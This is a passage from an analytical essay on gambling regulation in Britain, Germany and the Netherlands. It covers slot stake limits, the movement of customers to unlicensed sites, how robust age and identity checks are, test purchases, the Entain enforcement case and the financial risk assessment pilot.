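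The Commission reported neither revenue nor market shares in its review, and it warned that the lockdowns made changes in behaviour hard to attribute to the ban. In May 2021 the research organisation Greo appointed NatCen Social Research to carry out a full evaluation. The planned outcomes included gamblers' debts, bankruptcies, relapses and use of self-exclusion, but not how customers were divided among operators, so even a thorough evaluation would not settle whether there was a first-mover penalty.

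### The limits on slot stakes

The stake limits for online slots took effect in 2025, a more ordinary year. Operators could previously set their own maximum stakes. A limit of £5 a spin began for all adults on 9 April, and a lower limit of £2 began for those aged 18 to 24 on 21 May.

A lot of money was at stake. According to the Gambling Commission, slots produced £4.2bn of the £7.8bn that licensed operators earned from online casino games, betting and bingo in the year to March 2025. Both figures are gross gambling yield, the money customers bet minus their winnings.

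The Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026) lets readers compare the last three months before the limits with the same three months a year later. It covers the biggest operators, which have about 70% of the online market.

| Online slots, biggest operators | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross gambling yield | £689m | £773m | +12% |
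| Spins | 23.4bn | 25.1bn | +7% |
| Average active accounts per month | 4.5m | 4.8m | +6% |
| Yield per spin | 2.94p | 3.08p | +5% |

Operators took slightly more per spin after the limits than before, possibly because few customers had been staking close to £5. If a slot game keeps 5p of every £1 staked, an average loss of 3p a spin corresponds to an average stake of only 60p. The limits would then have directly affected only a small group of heavy gamblers. Those are the customers an operator would have risked losing if it had been the only one to introduce a £5 limit.

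There are some signs of shorter play. The average number of spins in a session fell from 136 to 124, and the yield per session from £4.01 to £3.82, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). But some operators had changed how they measured sessions, so part of the fall may come from that change.

Yield was already growing strongly soon after the limits took effect. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2025) reports that slots yield for April to June 2025 was 14% higher than a year earlier. Tupikova's *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (2026) reports that online casino yield across all licensed operators rose by 14.8% to £5.7bn in the year to March 2026. Online betting yield, which the slot limits didn't affect, fell by 6.6%.

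Online casino yield continued to rise in the latest quarterly figures, from £1.49bn in January to March 2026 to £1.61bn in April to June, according to *UK gambling yield reaches £4.7 billion as betting premises numbers fall* (Evans, 2026). These figures are harder to connect to the stake limits, partly because the tax on online gaming went up in April 2026 and may have changed what operators offered customers.

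So the licensed market grew despite the limits, although it might have grown faster without them. This should reassure anyone who feared that a common rule would ruin the industry, but it is much weaker evidence about competition between operators. The Commission adds the biggest operators together, so the total might not have changed even if 100,000 people had moved their accounts from one to another. The release to March 2026 was also the last in the series.

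The biggest operators seem to have roughly kept pace with the smaller ones, or fallen slightly behind. Their slots yield grew by 14% in the first quarter under the limits and by 12% in the fourth, while all licensed online casinos grew by 14.8% over the year. The difference is too small to conclude much from, and the Commission advises against comparing the two sets of figures because one may include free bets and bonuses.

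### What would show that the penalty had gone

Stable market shares before and after a rule would fit the claim that it removed the penalty for being first, but they would prove it only if some operator had acted first and lost market share. In the two-firm example, each firm starts with 100 of the 200 customers. When only A checks, it keeps 85 and its share falls from 50% to 42.5%. When B has to check too, each firm has 97 and A's share returns to 50%. That fall and recovery would be strong evidence that there was a penalty and that the rule removed it.

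If neither firm had checked before the rule, each would have had a 50% share both before and after it. The shares would have been the same whether A would have lost 15 customers or none by checking alone.

In practice, customers who left A for B may also have got used to B's site and never come back, in which case A's share would stop falling but not recover. Sign-ups would react faster, since new customers have no old account to return to. The most useful evidence would therefore be each operator's monthly sign-ups and revenue, and the date each one introduced the safeguard.

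Entain's decline and recovery provide part of the evidence, but an industry code loosened the checks before the company recovered. The case therefore can't show what a stricter licence condition would have done.

Analysts follow competition between operators more closely than the pooled official figures allow. The consultancy EK Gaming sells a $5,000 report, *UK Online Gambling Monitor 1Q26 Update* (2026), that covers the effect of the market's "longer tail" of operators. But a shift towards smaller companies could have many causes, and when every operator faces the same limit on the same day, market shares alone can't show what acting first would have cost.

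The age checks of 2019 would be a better test, because some operators had adopted them early and almost a year passed before a lockdown. The Commission is well placed to run this test because operators report their gross gambling yield to it in their regulatory returns, and it knows from its consultation some of the operators that already verified customers before the first deposit.

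## Did customers move to unlicensed sites instead?

A common rule protects a company only from rivals that must also follow it. For its first seven years, Britain's age verification duty did not apply to online operators that kept all their equipment abroad. The Department of Culture, Media and Sport's *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* (2014), the explanatory notes to the law that closed this gap, describes the earlier rules. An operator needed a British licence only if at least one piece of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain. A company with all its servers in Gibraltar could take British bets without a licence. It could also advertise in Britain, as could companies in the European Economic Area and in four places on a government "White List": Alderney, Antigua and Barbuda, the Isle of Man and Tasmania.

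The notes give no estimate of these operators' share of the market, but it was probably substantial. In a 2010 impact assessment, the UK government expected operators already active in the British market to bear the main costs of licensing everyone who served British customers. The Gibraltar operators' trade body also had enough at stake to challenge the Act in the High Court. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the challenge delayed the Act's start by a month, to 1 November 2014.

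The licence conditions of 2007 did not bind every operator, because one that disliked them could move its servers abroad. The usual account of British age checks implies otherwise. Yet the charity worker in the Oxford study knew of no child who had gambled since 2007 by just ticking a box to confirm their age, perhaps partly because some foreign licences also required age checks. Operators may also have lost fewer customers to the checks than they had feared.

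The 2014 Act made the licence requirement depend on where the customer is, so a foreign company without a licence now has to keep British customers off its site. The Act also abolished the White List and made it an offence to advertise an unlicensed site that people in Britain can use. An established offshore bookmaker that wanted to keep advertising therefore had to get a licence, and its customers could keep using it.

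The Sport and Recreation Alliance (2014) warned that people looking for the best odds and offers would use foreign sites even if the authorities blocked those sites. The consultancy Deloitte found that industry leaders were unsure how far unlicensed operators would try to enter the market. A year after the Act took effect, SBC News' *Industry Snapshot* (2015) described a wave of mergers among licensed companies and argued that the new tax on them had mattered more than the licence.

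### Stricter limits in Germany and the Netherlands

Since July 2021, Germany has capped each customer's total deposits across all licensed sites. The standard limit is €1,000 a month, and a central system called LUGAS tracks each customer's total. Approved customers can deposit up to €10,000, according to SBC News (2026). A customer who reaches the limit at one licensed company can't carry on at another, which solves the problem Paf's chief executive complained of in Finland. But a customer who wants to deposit more can then do so only at an unlicensed site.

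The German regulator, the GGL, paid for a study of how many customers move to unlicensed sites. The Blockchain Research Lab's *Assessing the Black Market for Online Gambling in Germany* (2026) combined a review of earlier approaches with a survey of gamblers. It found a channelisation rate, the share of the market held by licensed operators, of 77.03%. Unlicensed operators' revenue rose by 17%, from €466m in 2023 to €547m in 2024, according to Focus Gaming News' *German gambling regulator shines light on growing black market in new report*.

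We can't infer the deposit limit's effect from the 77% without a comparable figure from before July 2021. The limit was already in force in both 2023 and 2024, so its introduction doesn't directly explain the growth between those years.

Licensed operators think the true rate is much lower. A 2023 University of Leipzig study, commissioned by two of their trade associations, put it at just over 50%, according to Focus Gaming News' *Operators question the figures as regulator’s report shows rise in German gambling*. SoloAzar cites a consultancy's estimate as low as 36%, and a Handelsblatt Research Institute study that put unlicensed sites' share of online casino games and slots at 70–80%. A low rate helps the operators argue for looser limits, while the GGL has some reason to prefer a high one. The estimate for casino games still deserves attention, because German limits on deposits and speed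 of play affect those games most.

The Dutch figures are more informative. Since October 2024, operators in the Netherlands have had to enforce monthly net deposit limits of €700, or €300 for customers aged 18 to 24. The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, later reported that players were losing less and that very large losses had dropped significantly, according to InterGame. It also found that 91% of players used licensed sites but that half the money went to unlicensed ones. SBC News (2026) put the share of players using licensed sites at about 94%.

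Licensed sites can have a large share of players but a much smaller share of the money, because some gamblers spend far more than others. Suppose 94 people each lose €50 a month on licensed sites and six each lose €700 a month on unlicensed ones. Licensed operators then have 94% of the players but only 53% of the money. A deposit limit mainly affects the heaviest spenders, so the number of players on licensed sites could stay almost unchanged while much of the money moved to unlicensed ones.

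Licensed sites' share of online gambling revenue fell during 2025 (SBC News, 2026). SoloAzar's *Monitoring Report Spring 2026* (2026) gives the licensed operators' revenue for the same periods, so the two sources together allow an estimate of what unlicensed sites earned.

| Dutch online gambling | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed operators' revenue | €600m | €602m |
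| Licensed share of money | 56% | 53% |
| Implied unlicensed revenue | About €471m | About €534m |

Licensed revenue barely changed, so its share of the market fell because unlicensed sites grew. The regulator's chair, Michel Groothuizen, said its own protective measures, including the deposit limits, might be one cause. He also mentioned cryptocurrency gambling and AI, and said illegal markets were growing in other European countries too.

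A tax rise also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the deposit limits. The Dutch gambling tax rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). The first rise came three months after the deposit limits, and both came before the first money figure in the table. No new limit or tax rate therefore took effect during the 2025 fall, though the fall may have been a delayed response if heavy gamblers took some months to find other sites.

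The fall in the licensed share may not be real. For early 2025, SBC News reported a share of 56% in one article and about 49% in another published a day later, a gap more than twice as large as the fall.

### How large is Britain's illegal market?

The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, has declined to estimate the scale of any move to unlicensed sites. Its researchers compared three methods in *Illegal online gambling* (2025) and judged none of them ready.

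One way to estimate losses on illegal sites is to multiply the time people spend there by what they probably lose per minute. The Gambling Commission estimated that people spent 293 million minutes on these sites in May 2024, with a range of 135 million to 574 million. Customers of licensed slots lost about 24p a minute in March 2025. At that rate, losses for May 2024 alone would be between £32m and £138m. But people don't gamble for every minute they spend on a site, and casino games cost them far more per minute than slots. The Commission also has no usable rate for betting, the most common activity among the 117 users of illegal sites it surveyed.

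Another method compares traffic to legal and illegal sites and scales up from the known revenue of the legal ones. The result is very sensitive to small errors, and the Commission calculated that being wrong by half a percentage point would change it by £34.5m. The Commission rejected the remaining method, asking gamblers what they spent, because people remember their gambling losses badly and often don't know whether a site has a licence.

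The industry has relied on that last method. Its trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, commissioned Frontier Economics to survey more than 6,000 people. According to SBC News (2024), Frontier estimated from the survey that 1.5 million people used illegal sites or messaging apps and staked £2.7bn a year there, about 2.1% of what customers staked with licensed companies. By the council's own account on PoliticsHome, 54% of players didn't realise that the sites they used were unregulated. Players who don't know that a site is illegal can hardly give reliable answers about their illegal gambling.

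By 2026 speakers at the Council's annual meeting were still citing 1.5 million people, but now put the stakes at around £10bn (The House, *The illegal gambling market*, 2026). In November the Council forecast that people would stake £500m with illegal operators during the jump racing season. *BGC Black Market Jump Racing Estimate Comes Without a Method* (Tupikova, 2026) points out that the press release didn't explain how the Council had reached that figure.

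The market also looks bigger when measured by stakes than by revenue, because gamblers win most of the money back and bet it again. Licensed companies kept about £10.9bn of £128bn in stakes, or 8.5%. If illegal sites keep the same proportion, stakes of £10bn would give them revenue of about £850m. *The UK's Illegal Gambling Problem Is Real*, a promotional article in The Redditch Standard, quotes another industry estimate close to this, of £800m for 2025 against roughly £8bn for licensed online operators, but doesn't name its source. Even on these figures, licensed companies have about 91% of online revenue.

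The Commission's own count, published in November 2026, found that about 1% of adults in Great Britain, and 4% of online gamblers, had used an illegal site in the past year (Halvorsen, 2026, *UKGC*). That is roughly half a million people, a third of the industry's number, though the industry also counted gambling through social media. Like the Dutch headcount, the Commission's count doesn't measure how much money illegal sites take in, an objection reported in *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline* (Tupikova, 2026).

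The trend in illegal gambling is better evidence of leakage than its size. The Gambling Commission found no overall increase in the use of illegal sites between May 2024 and July 2025. *Illegal gambling* (Livesley, 2026) extended the data to February 2026 and still found no sustained growth. The £5 limit on slot stakes took effect in April 2025, near the middle of this period. If it had driven large numbers of gamblers to illegal sites, the time spent on those sites should have gone up. The data are too imprecise to rule out that a few hundred heavy spenders moved.

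### Why people use illegal sites

Many customers who use unlicensed sites still use licensed ones too. In October 2026 the Commission published a study of bank records that people had agreed to share, which included 3,426 payments to illegal operators (Tupikova, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*, 2026). Of those who had paid such operators repeatedly, 91% also used licensed ones, and 45% scored in the problem gambling range on a standard questionnaire (Gambling.com, *UKGC Study*, 2026). A licensed operator might therefore still count someone as an active customer when most of that person's gambling money has moved to illegal sites.

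Getting around self-exclusion seems to be a stronger motive for using unlicensed sites than avoiding checks. The Commission looked at estimated search volumes for August 2025. Three phrases for casinos outside GAMSTOP drew more than 15,000 searches, and "crypto casino" drew 1,220. The data provider had no figures for phrases about avoiding identity, affordability or age checks, possibly because too few people typed them. However, search engines are only one route to these sites. Gambling.com's *Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that later Commission research found two key reasons for using illegal sites: looking for sites outside GAMSTOP and wariness of data checks.

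A licensed company loses a customer when an adult refuses to upload a bank statement. A self-excluded gambler who uses an illegal site takes no revenue the company could lawfully have earned, because it may not accept that gambler. For the public, the self-excluded gambler is the worse case, because the safeguard has failed someone who asked to be excluded.

The Gambling Commission also describes people who find illegal sites through friends and forums, and others who end up on one by accident. The proportions remain unknown. The Campaign for Fairer Gambling promoted research attributing nearly all illegal revenue to self-excluded and under-age players. *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue for Illegal Gambling*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, carried its press release. That conclusion supports the campaign's case for tighter regulation, and the industry similarly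 benefits from blaming checks and taxes.

It will be harder from now on to tell why customers move to unlicensed sites. Britain's tax on online gaming rose from 21% to 40% of revenue in April 2026. Operators can recover some of that by cutting bonuses or offering worse odds, which gives customers a reason to leave that is unrelated to safeguards. Three months later, the Gambling Commission announced that it would introduce financial risk assessments in stages (*Blog posts*, 2026). If illegal sites grow in 2027, the industry will be able to blame either the tax or the assessments.

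### Age checks on pornography sites

Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to check the ages of visitors from the United Kingdom. The sites don't need a licence, so the regulator, Ofcom, can't revoke one and relies on fines and court orders instead. A site that ignores the rule can gain visitors from sites that follow it, just as an unlicensed casino can gain customers from licensed ones.

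Virtual private networks (VPNs) distort comparisons of traffic between sites that check ages and sites that don't. A VPN makes a visitor appear to be in another country, where the site doesn't require proof of age. Suppose British visits to a site that checks ages fall from 100 to 60, while visits to one that doesn't rise from 100 to 120. The first site seems to have lost 40 visits. If 15 of those still happen through a VPN, without an age check, the site has lost only 25, and the second site's 20 extra visits could account for most of them.

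According to Livesley, Ofcom's data show that VPN use rose sharply in July 2025, then fell steadily to about 40% above its earlier level. Figures from the first few weeks would therefore exaggerate the lasting loss of British visitors.

Growth in VPN use also affects the Gambling Commission's data, because VPNs hide visits to illegal casinos. The Commission was already adding 30% to its traffic estimates to allow for this. If hidden traffic grew in line with VPN use, the addition should now be 42%, which would raise the total by about 9%, a small change compared with the other errors in the estimate.

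A VPN is less useful for avoiding the identity checks required by a British gambling licence. A licensed bookmaker has to identify its customers wherever they seem to be, and customers need an account in their own name to collect their winnings. Someone who wants to avoid the checks has to find a bookmaker without a British licence.

### Tools against unlicensed sellers

The British government has committed £26m over three years to tackling illegal gambling, and the first £7m arrived in spring 2026. Halvorsen reports a large increase in activity since then.

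| Gambling Commission action | Previous financial year | April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses reported to search engines | 397,527 | 7,824,932 |
| Web addresses removed | 266,667 | 3,038,969 |
| Websites referred to search engines for delisting | 1,068 | 2,201 |
| Websites taken down or blocked for British visitors | 1,134 | 1,668 |
| Cease-and-desist notices | 741 | 1,005 |

These numbers measure effort better than results. Search engines removed 67% of the reported addresses in the earlier period and 39% in the later one, though they may still be working through the backlog. An operator can also replace a lost address cheaply. The Commission found only about 1,000 illegal sites with British visitors in its earlier traffic data, so the millions of addresses must lead to far fewer businesses.

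Payments are harder to replace. Between January and early November 2026, the Commission referred more than £40m in suspected criminal funds for freezing, according to Gambling.com's *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026). The bank study shows that some customers still pay illegal sites through ordinary accounts, where a bank could in principle block the payments. Cryptocurrency payments bypass the bank, and payment blocking has no effect on free products, such as open-weight AI models.

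Advertising rules work best on people who aren't looking for an illegal site. In the industry's survey, 22% of respondents said they had learned of such sites from social media adverts, and 13% from sponsorship. In January 2026 the Commission's executive director, Tim Miller, accused Meta of knowing about illegal gambling adverts before anyone reported them, according to Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission calls for industry alignment to combat illegal gambling*. He also wanted to force companies with "a foot in both camps" to choose between the legal and illegal markets. The threat is strongest against game and software suppliers that hold British licences, because the Commission can revoke those licences. In Germany, the regulator (GGL) is pursuing payment companies, affiliates and platforms as well as operators, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

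There is little evidence on which of these tools works. The Gambling Commission often uses several against the same site and says it can't always isolate the effect of each. The flat trend to February 2026 also came before most of the new funding, so the recent campaign can't explain it.

Leakage in Britain probably stayed small mainly because most customers had little reason to leave licensed sites. An age check happens once, and few people were staking more than £5 a spin. The established offshore brands also wanted to keep advertising, so the 2014 Act could bring them under the licence rather than leave them as unlicensed competitors. German and Dutch limits, by contrast, stop some customers from spending as much as they want with licensed companies, and both countries appear to lose a larger share of spending to unlicensed sites. Differences in tax and measurement make that comparison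 uncertain, but the Dutch split between players and money is consistent with this explanation.

That split also changes the break-even point in the two-firm example, where every customer was worth £10. If the first customer to leave for an unlicensed seller were a heavy gambler worth £140, losing that one customer would cost the firm more than the common rule saved it.

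## How did regulators decide that a control was robust?

John Carr, the children's safety campaigner, wrote in HuffPost UK that companies applying for an online gambling licence had to show they had "a robust method" of verifying that all their customers were adults. Neither the *Gambling Act 2005* nor the codes that operators had to follow set a standard that a method could pass or fail, such as letting in no more than one child in a hundred, though Carr's phrase suggests one.

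Under the Act, a company charged with letting a child gamble has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to find out the customer's age and reasonably believed that the customer was old enough, according to Carran's critique of the British rules, *Minors and Gambling Regulation* (2013). When she wrote, no court had decided which steps counted as reasonable.

The code listed procedures instead of results. Besides the tick box and the check within 72 hours, the December 2011 edition required operators to warn customers that under-age gambling is an offence, train their staff and review their policies regularly. The current provision, the Gambling Commission's *3.2.11*, requires operators to monitor whether their procedures work and to train customer service staff to examine other identification when the first check fails. The provision contains neither an error rate nor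 the word "robust".

The same provision requires operators to make "all reasonable improvements" to their age checks as technology and information get better. In principle, this could shorten the time that the first operator to adopt a better check is at a disadvantage, because once it has shown that the check is affordable, the Commission can argue that its rivals should adopt it too.

Politicians were using the word "robust" before the Act took effect. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in *Internet Gambling* (2005), the minister Lord Davies of Oldham said that the National Lottery had "the most robust system of all on age verification", and cited its record over the years. He was comparing it with other systems and didn't say how good a system had to be.

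The Gambling Commission came closest to defining "robust" when it made identity verification a licence condition in 2019. An operator had to satisfy itself that it had established the customer's identity "as robustly as possible", and be able to show the Commission how. At a minimum, the check should assure the operator that the customer exists and that the name, address and date of birth belong to that person.

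Some operators wanted more guidance, especially on which documents were acceptable. The Commission refused to prescribe a method because the data belong to outside companies, which it would in effect have had to regulate as well. It also thought any list of acceptable documents would go out of date.

This flexibility puts stricter operators at a disadvantage. Suppose one operator accepts a customer whose surname and postcode match a record, and another also requires a matching first name and date of birth. The second will ask for a passport from some people whom the first would sign up without one. Both may believe they comply with the licence condition, but the stricter one still loses customers to the other. A common rule removes the first-mover penalty only as far as the regulator makes operators apply it in the same way.

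### How an electronic age check works

The operator usually pays a company such as Experian to look for the customer's name, address and date of birth in official and financial records. These records mostly cover adults, so a match is good evidence that the named person is at least 18.

The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the customer is a child. Adults who have just moved to Britain, or have never borrowed money, may be missing from the records too. A company also can't use the records to tell a 12-year-old from a 15-year-old, as Nash and colleagues pointed out, so the method suits gambling better than products with a lower age limit.

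After the search, the data company may report how confident it is in the match rather than a simple yes or no. If the confidence is too low, the operator can ask it to search more records. If that fails, the operator can ask the customer for a passport, driving licence or recent utility bill. The operator therefore has to decide how much confidence is enough, and a lower threshold means fewer customers face further checks.

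In about 2013, the searches missed perhaps 10% to 15% of British adults, but about 40% of adults in European countries where companies had poor access to records. Before the 2007 rules, Pinsent Masons described a British system that could accept a customer, reject them or hold the transaction for a manual check. Two or three customers in ten needed the manual check, which might involve faxing a driving licence and a utility bill. The British figures come from different systems, but they suggest that the share of adults who faced any real inconvenience roughly halved.

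None of these percentages measures how many children the check keeps out. Suppose 1,000 adults and 20 children try to register, and the search confirms 850 adults. Fifteen children give their own names and fail, while the other five give a parent's details and pass because the parent is in the records. The operator can truthfully report that its search covers 85% of adults, even though a quarter of the children got in.

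The Commission considered making operators compare the name on the account with the name on the payment card. It mainly wanted to stop gamblers from using a relative's card without permission. Most operators objected that card payments didn't verify the cardholder's name, and the Commission dropped the idea after consulting payment experts. Operators could still question a customer who entered a cardholder's name that clearly didn't match the account. A child who used both a parent's name and card would have passed either check.

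### Audits and test purchases

The annual audits in the Oxford study covered far more than age checks. eCOGRA, the main company providing them, looked at areas including payments to players, record-keeping, security, advertising and controls on money laundering. An auditor can establish that an operator has a procedure for checking ages and follows it, but testing whether the procedure stops children requires a child, or someone imitating one, to try to get past it.

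A test purchase is a way to check whether a control is robust. In the Commission's online tests, the tester tried to pay with a debit card linked to a child's bank account. Carran reported the results alongside those for betting shops and arcades. The table also includes NCH's 2004 test and Greenwich Council's test of online alcohol sellers, which Carr described.

| Test | Businesses tested | Share that failed |
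|---|---|---|
| NCH, 2004 | 37 gambling sites | 81% |
| Greenwich Council, May 2009 | 4 online alcohol sellers | 100% |
| Gambling Commission, May 2009 | 100 betting shops, in a group with known failings | 98% |
| Gambling Commission, published July 2009 | Gambling sites | 2.2%, with another 2.5% inconclusive |
| Gambling Commission, December 2009 | Betting shops | 36% |
| Gambling Commission, June 2010 | Adult gaming centres | 29% |

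The share of gambling sites that failed age-check tests fell from 81% to between 2% and 5%, which is the best evidence that British age checks worked. Both tests used a debit card that a child could hold. However, NCH tested sites wherever they were based, whereas the Commission didn't test sites licensed elsewhere or operating illegally, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the worst sites.

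The Commission's tests also covered only one way of getting round a check. They didn't show what would happen if a child used a prepaid card, a bank transfer or an adult's account.

Betting shops did much worse than websites, probably because a website can check every new customer automatically, whereas a cashier has to judge who looks young and challenge them. The Commission's pressure seems to have helped the shops, but the first group included only shops with known problems, so the failure rate would probably have been lower in a wider sample anyway.

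Shops that failed could face new conditions on their licences. According to the Gambling Commission, these included asking for identification from anyone who looked under 21 or 25, running regular test purchases, and fitting magnetic locks or infra-red beams that alert staff when someone comes in. Casinos open to the public must now carry out test purchases, or join a collective programme, and send the results to the Commission. The online age provision doesn't contain that duty, so online operators can comply with it without publishing or reporting a failure rate.

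The Commission has run its own online tests, and before the 2019 reform it planned more to find weak age checks, according to CMS's *Gambling Commission publishes response to child and young person protection report*. It has also had gaps in its knowledge of physical premises. Harris Hagan reported that the two smallest classes of operator were exempt from compulsory testing, and that fewer than 20% of the smallest sent in results by the deadline for 2022–23. The Commission proposed ending the exemption because a test can cost well under £50.

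### Why were there so few reports of children gambling?

A test purchase is more informative than a count of reports because the tester knows how many attempts there were. One regulator counted fewer than 20 reports a year, which could mean that about 20 children gambled and operators caught them all, or that 1,000 did and operators caught about one in fifty.

Once an operator has accepted a parent's details from a child, it has little reason to check again and may learn about the child only if the parent complains. A parent who discovers the gambling can complain and get the child's deposits back.

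Carran thought the law itself was weak. The Commission had about 60 field officers for nearly 3,000 licences. The Act allowed but did not require it to prosecute, and she found no reported prosecution under the part of the Act that protects children. She also argued that the defence of taking reasonable steps encouraged companies to focus on having a valid policy rather than on keeping children out.

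In her view, companies mostly behaved well out of goodwill and concern for their reputations. If so, people give the licence too much credit for Britain's age checks. But gambling companies had reputations to protect in 2004 too, and most sites in NCH's test still let the girl in. The Commission can also penalise operators without going to a criminal court, so the absence of prosecutions doesn't mean there was no enforcement.

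Carran cited a survey in which 18% of children aged 11 to 15 had spent money on gambling in the previous week. That figure is weak evidence about online checks, since only 2% had gambled online for money. The 18% may also include private bets and low-stake arcade machines, which are legal for children.

Carran accepted that a child would find it quite difficult to gamble online in their own name. She was more worried about children using the account of a parent, older sibling or friend, with or without permission. A survey quoted in Jumio's *Age & Identity Verification for Online Gambling* found that 6% of children aged 11 to 16 had gambled online through a parent's or guardian's account. Jumio, which sells identity checks, said that no system could stop a child who had the parent's login.

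Defenders of the checks can reply that most under-age gambling online happens through adults' accounts and isn't a failure of the check at registration. The figures are consistent with this but don't show what share of cases involve an adult's account. The defence is also only partial, because a face scan at every login would stop some of these children, though adults would have to repeat it on every visit instead of proving their age once. Carran suggested making it an offence to gamble on a child's behalf, as it is to buy alcohol for one, but thought such a law would probably be impossible to enforce.

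By 2023 the government regarded online age checks as effective, according to Biometric Update's *UK government says online age verification is effective*. The trade association for companies that sell the checks welcomed the conclusion. A trial of a different control later produced new evidence about some operators' identity checks.

### One customer, two Entain sites

The Commission also learns about weak controls by investigating individual operators. In August 2022, Entain agreed to pay £17m, the Commission's largest enforcement outcome until then. Of this, £14m was for its 13 websites and £3m for its betting shops, according to the Gambling Commission's *Entain to pay £17 million for regulatory failures* (2022).

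Coral blocked a customer who had spent £60,000 in a year and failed to show where the money came from. The customer was immediately able to open an account at Ladbrokes and deposit £30,000 in a day. Entain ran both sites through the same company, LC International. This control concerned money, but an age or identity check could fail in the same way if two brands didn't share their results.

A test of Coral alone would have shown a control that worked. The Commission's code already required operators to have procedures for identifying multiple accounts held by one customer. When drafting its 2019 identity condition, the Commission considered also requiring them to collect the information needed to link such accounts, including accounts elsewhere in the same group, but left this out because it thought the existing code was enough. The Entain case suggests that the problem was how the company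 applied the rule, not a missing rule.

The case also makes lost customers harder to measure. Coral lost this customer because of its control, but its parent company, Entain, did not. A company with several brands can appear to lose revenue by adding a control first at one brand when it is collecting that revenue through another.

Entain said its affordability checks had cost it nearly £100m in revenue in 2022, about seven times the online part of the settlement. The comparison is rough, because revenue isn't profit and the rules may not have required all of those checks. Still, a company that expected only an occasional payment of this size might have preferred it to running the checks.

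Losing the licence was a much stronger threat. The Commission's chief executive said that further serious breaches would make its removal "a very real possibility". If strict checks cost a tenth of online revenue, a one-in-ten chance of losing all of that revenue for the same period would cost about as much on average. The threat can therefore work even if an operator thinks it is unlikely to lose its licence.

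The Commission also added conditions to Entain's licence. A board member had to oversee an improvement plan, and an outside auditor had to review the company's compliance within 12 months. Rivals without such conditions faced less scrutiny, which may help explain why Entain became stricter than some of them.

### Ofcom's four criteria

Ofcom, which enforces age checks on pornography sites, has been more explicit about what it expects. Its January 2025 guidance on "highly effective" age checks gives four criteria. The Gambling Commission doesn't use them, but each has a rough equivalent in gambling.

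| Criterion | What Ofcom looks for | Nearest equivalent in gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | The method determines age correctly in test conditions | The data company's confidence in a match |
| Robustness | It also works in unexpected or real-world conditions | Test purchases |
| Reliability | It gives reproducible results based on trustworthy evidence | Searches of official and financial records |
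| Fairness | It avoids or minimises bias and discrimination | Documents as an alternative for adults missing from the records |

For Ofcom, robustness is only one part of a good age check. Robustness includes dealing with tricks that children can easily use. Carr and the Commission used the word more loosely, to mean the quality of the whole check.

The distinction between reliability and robustness is useful for judging a database search. The search may be reliable, because its records are trustworthy and the same details produce the same match. But it isn't very robust against a child who enters a parent's details, since most children know their parents' names, address and birthdays.

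Ofcom didn't set a numerical pass mark for any of the criteria either. A company knows what it has to consider, but it still has to judge how many mistakes Ofcom will tolerate.

### A trial before the rule

The Gambling Commission took a more experimental approach to financial risk assessments, the "frictionless" checks that the government proposed in *High stakes*. An assessment checks credit records for signs that a heavy spender is in financial trouble, such as defaults, serious arrears or a debt management plan. It doesn't estimate how much the customer can afford to lose.

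The pilot began in September 2024 with a group of the largest online operators. The Gambling Commission said the pilot was meant to test, among other things, whether the credit data were accurate and relevant, and how operators could use them. No operator took action against a customer because of an assessment.

In the first stage, the credit reference agencies ran about 530,000 checks on 300,000 accounts. The Gambling Commission reported that about 5% of the assessments failed to find a match, 4% because the agency couldn't identify the customer and 1% because of a problem with the data, such as a duplicate or an invalid entry. The second stage involved about 1.7 million checks on 860,000 accounts, according to InterGame's *Gambling Commission claims more financial risk check success*.

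Helen Rhodes, the Commission's director of major policy projects, reported the final results in a post, *Financial risk assessments pilot* (2026). Of the accounts that needed an assessment, 97% could be assessed without the customer doing anything, compared with the 80% the government had expected.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 active accounts. Just under 3% of them, or about 300, would spend enough to need an assessment. The government forecast that 20% of those 300 couldn't have a frictionless assessment, which is 60 accounts, or 0.6% of the total. At the pilot's rate of 3%, it would be nine of the 300, or about 0.1% of the total.

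The 0.1% figure understates how much the friction would affect an operator's revenue, because the nine customers are all heavy spenders who bring in far more than nine average ones. It also covers only the friction of getting the assessment. A customer who is assessed without noticing may then get a call about debt or a request to set a deposit limit. Rhodes accepted that operators see this as friction too, but said that helping people in financial difficulty was the purpose of the policy.

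The pilot tested whether the check could run smoothly, which matters for the first-mover penalty. It couldn't measure the penalty itself because nobody acted on the results, so it couldn't show whether customers would leave when an operator intervened.

It also found a problem with what Ofcom would call reliability. Racing Post's *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot* reported that different agencies could give different findings about the same person, and that this problem remained after the second stage. One operator might flag a customer whom a competitor using another agency would not. Helen Rhodes replied in a later post, *Financial risk assessments update* (2026), that the differences most likely came from agencies updating their records at different times or underestimating a customer's difficulties. She also said that operators' existing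 methods were even less consistent.

The trial's most revealing result was that some accounts had no match because the operator hadn't properly carried out the older checks on the customer's age or identity. Operators had let people register with an initial instead of a full name, or with a commercial address. Rhodes said that this potentially breached the existing rules. In August the Commission warned that such deficiencies had undermined the pilot (Evans, 2026, *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme*).

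If 3% of the 860,000 accounts in the second stage had no match, that would be about 26,000. Many probably belonged to people who had recently moved or changed their name, and Rhodes didn't say how many resulted from poor checks. A badly verified account also doesn't necessarily belong to a child. But the accounts in this stage belonged to some of the industry's highest-spending customers, at some of its largest companies, more than five years after identity verification had become a licence condition. Regulators could not have detected the unmatched accounts from the few reports of under-age gambling.

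On 7 July 2026, the Gambling Commission decided to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in stages (*Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). The thresholds again use net deposits.

| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | Customers under 25 and other high-risk groups |
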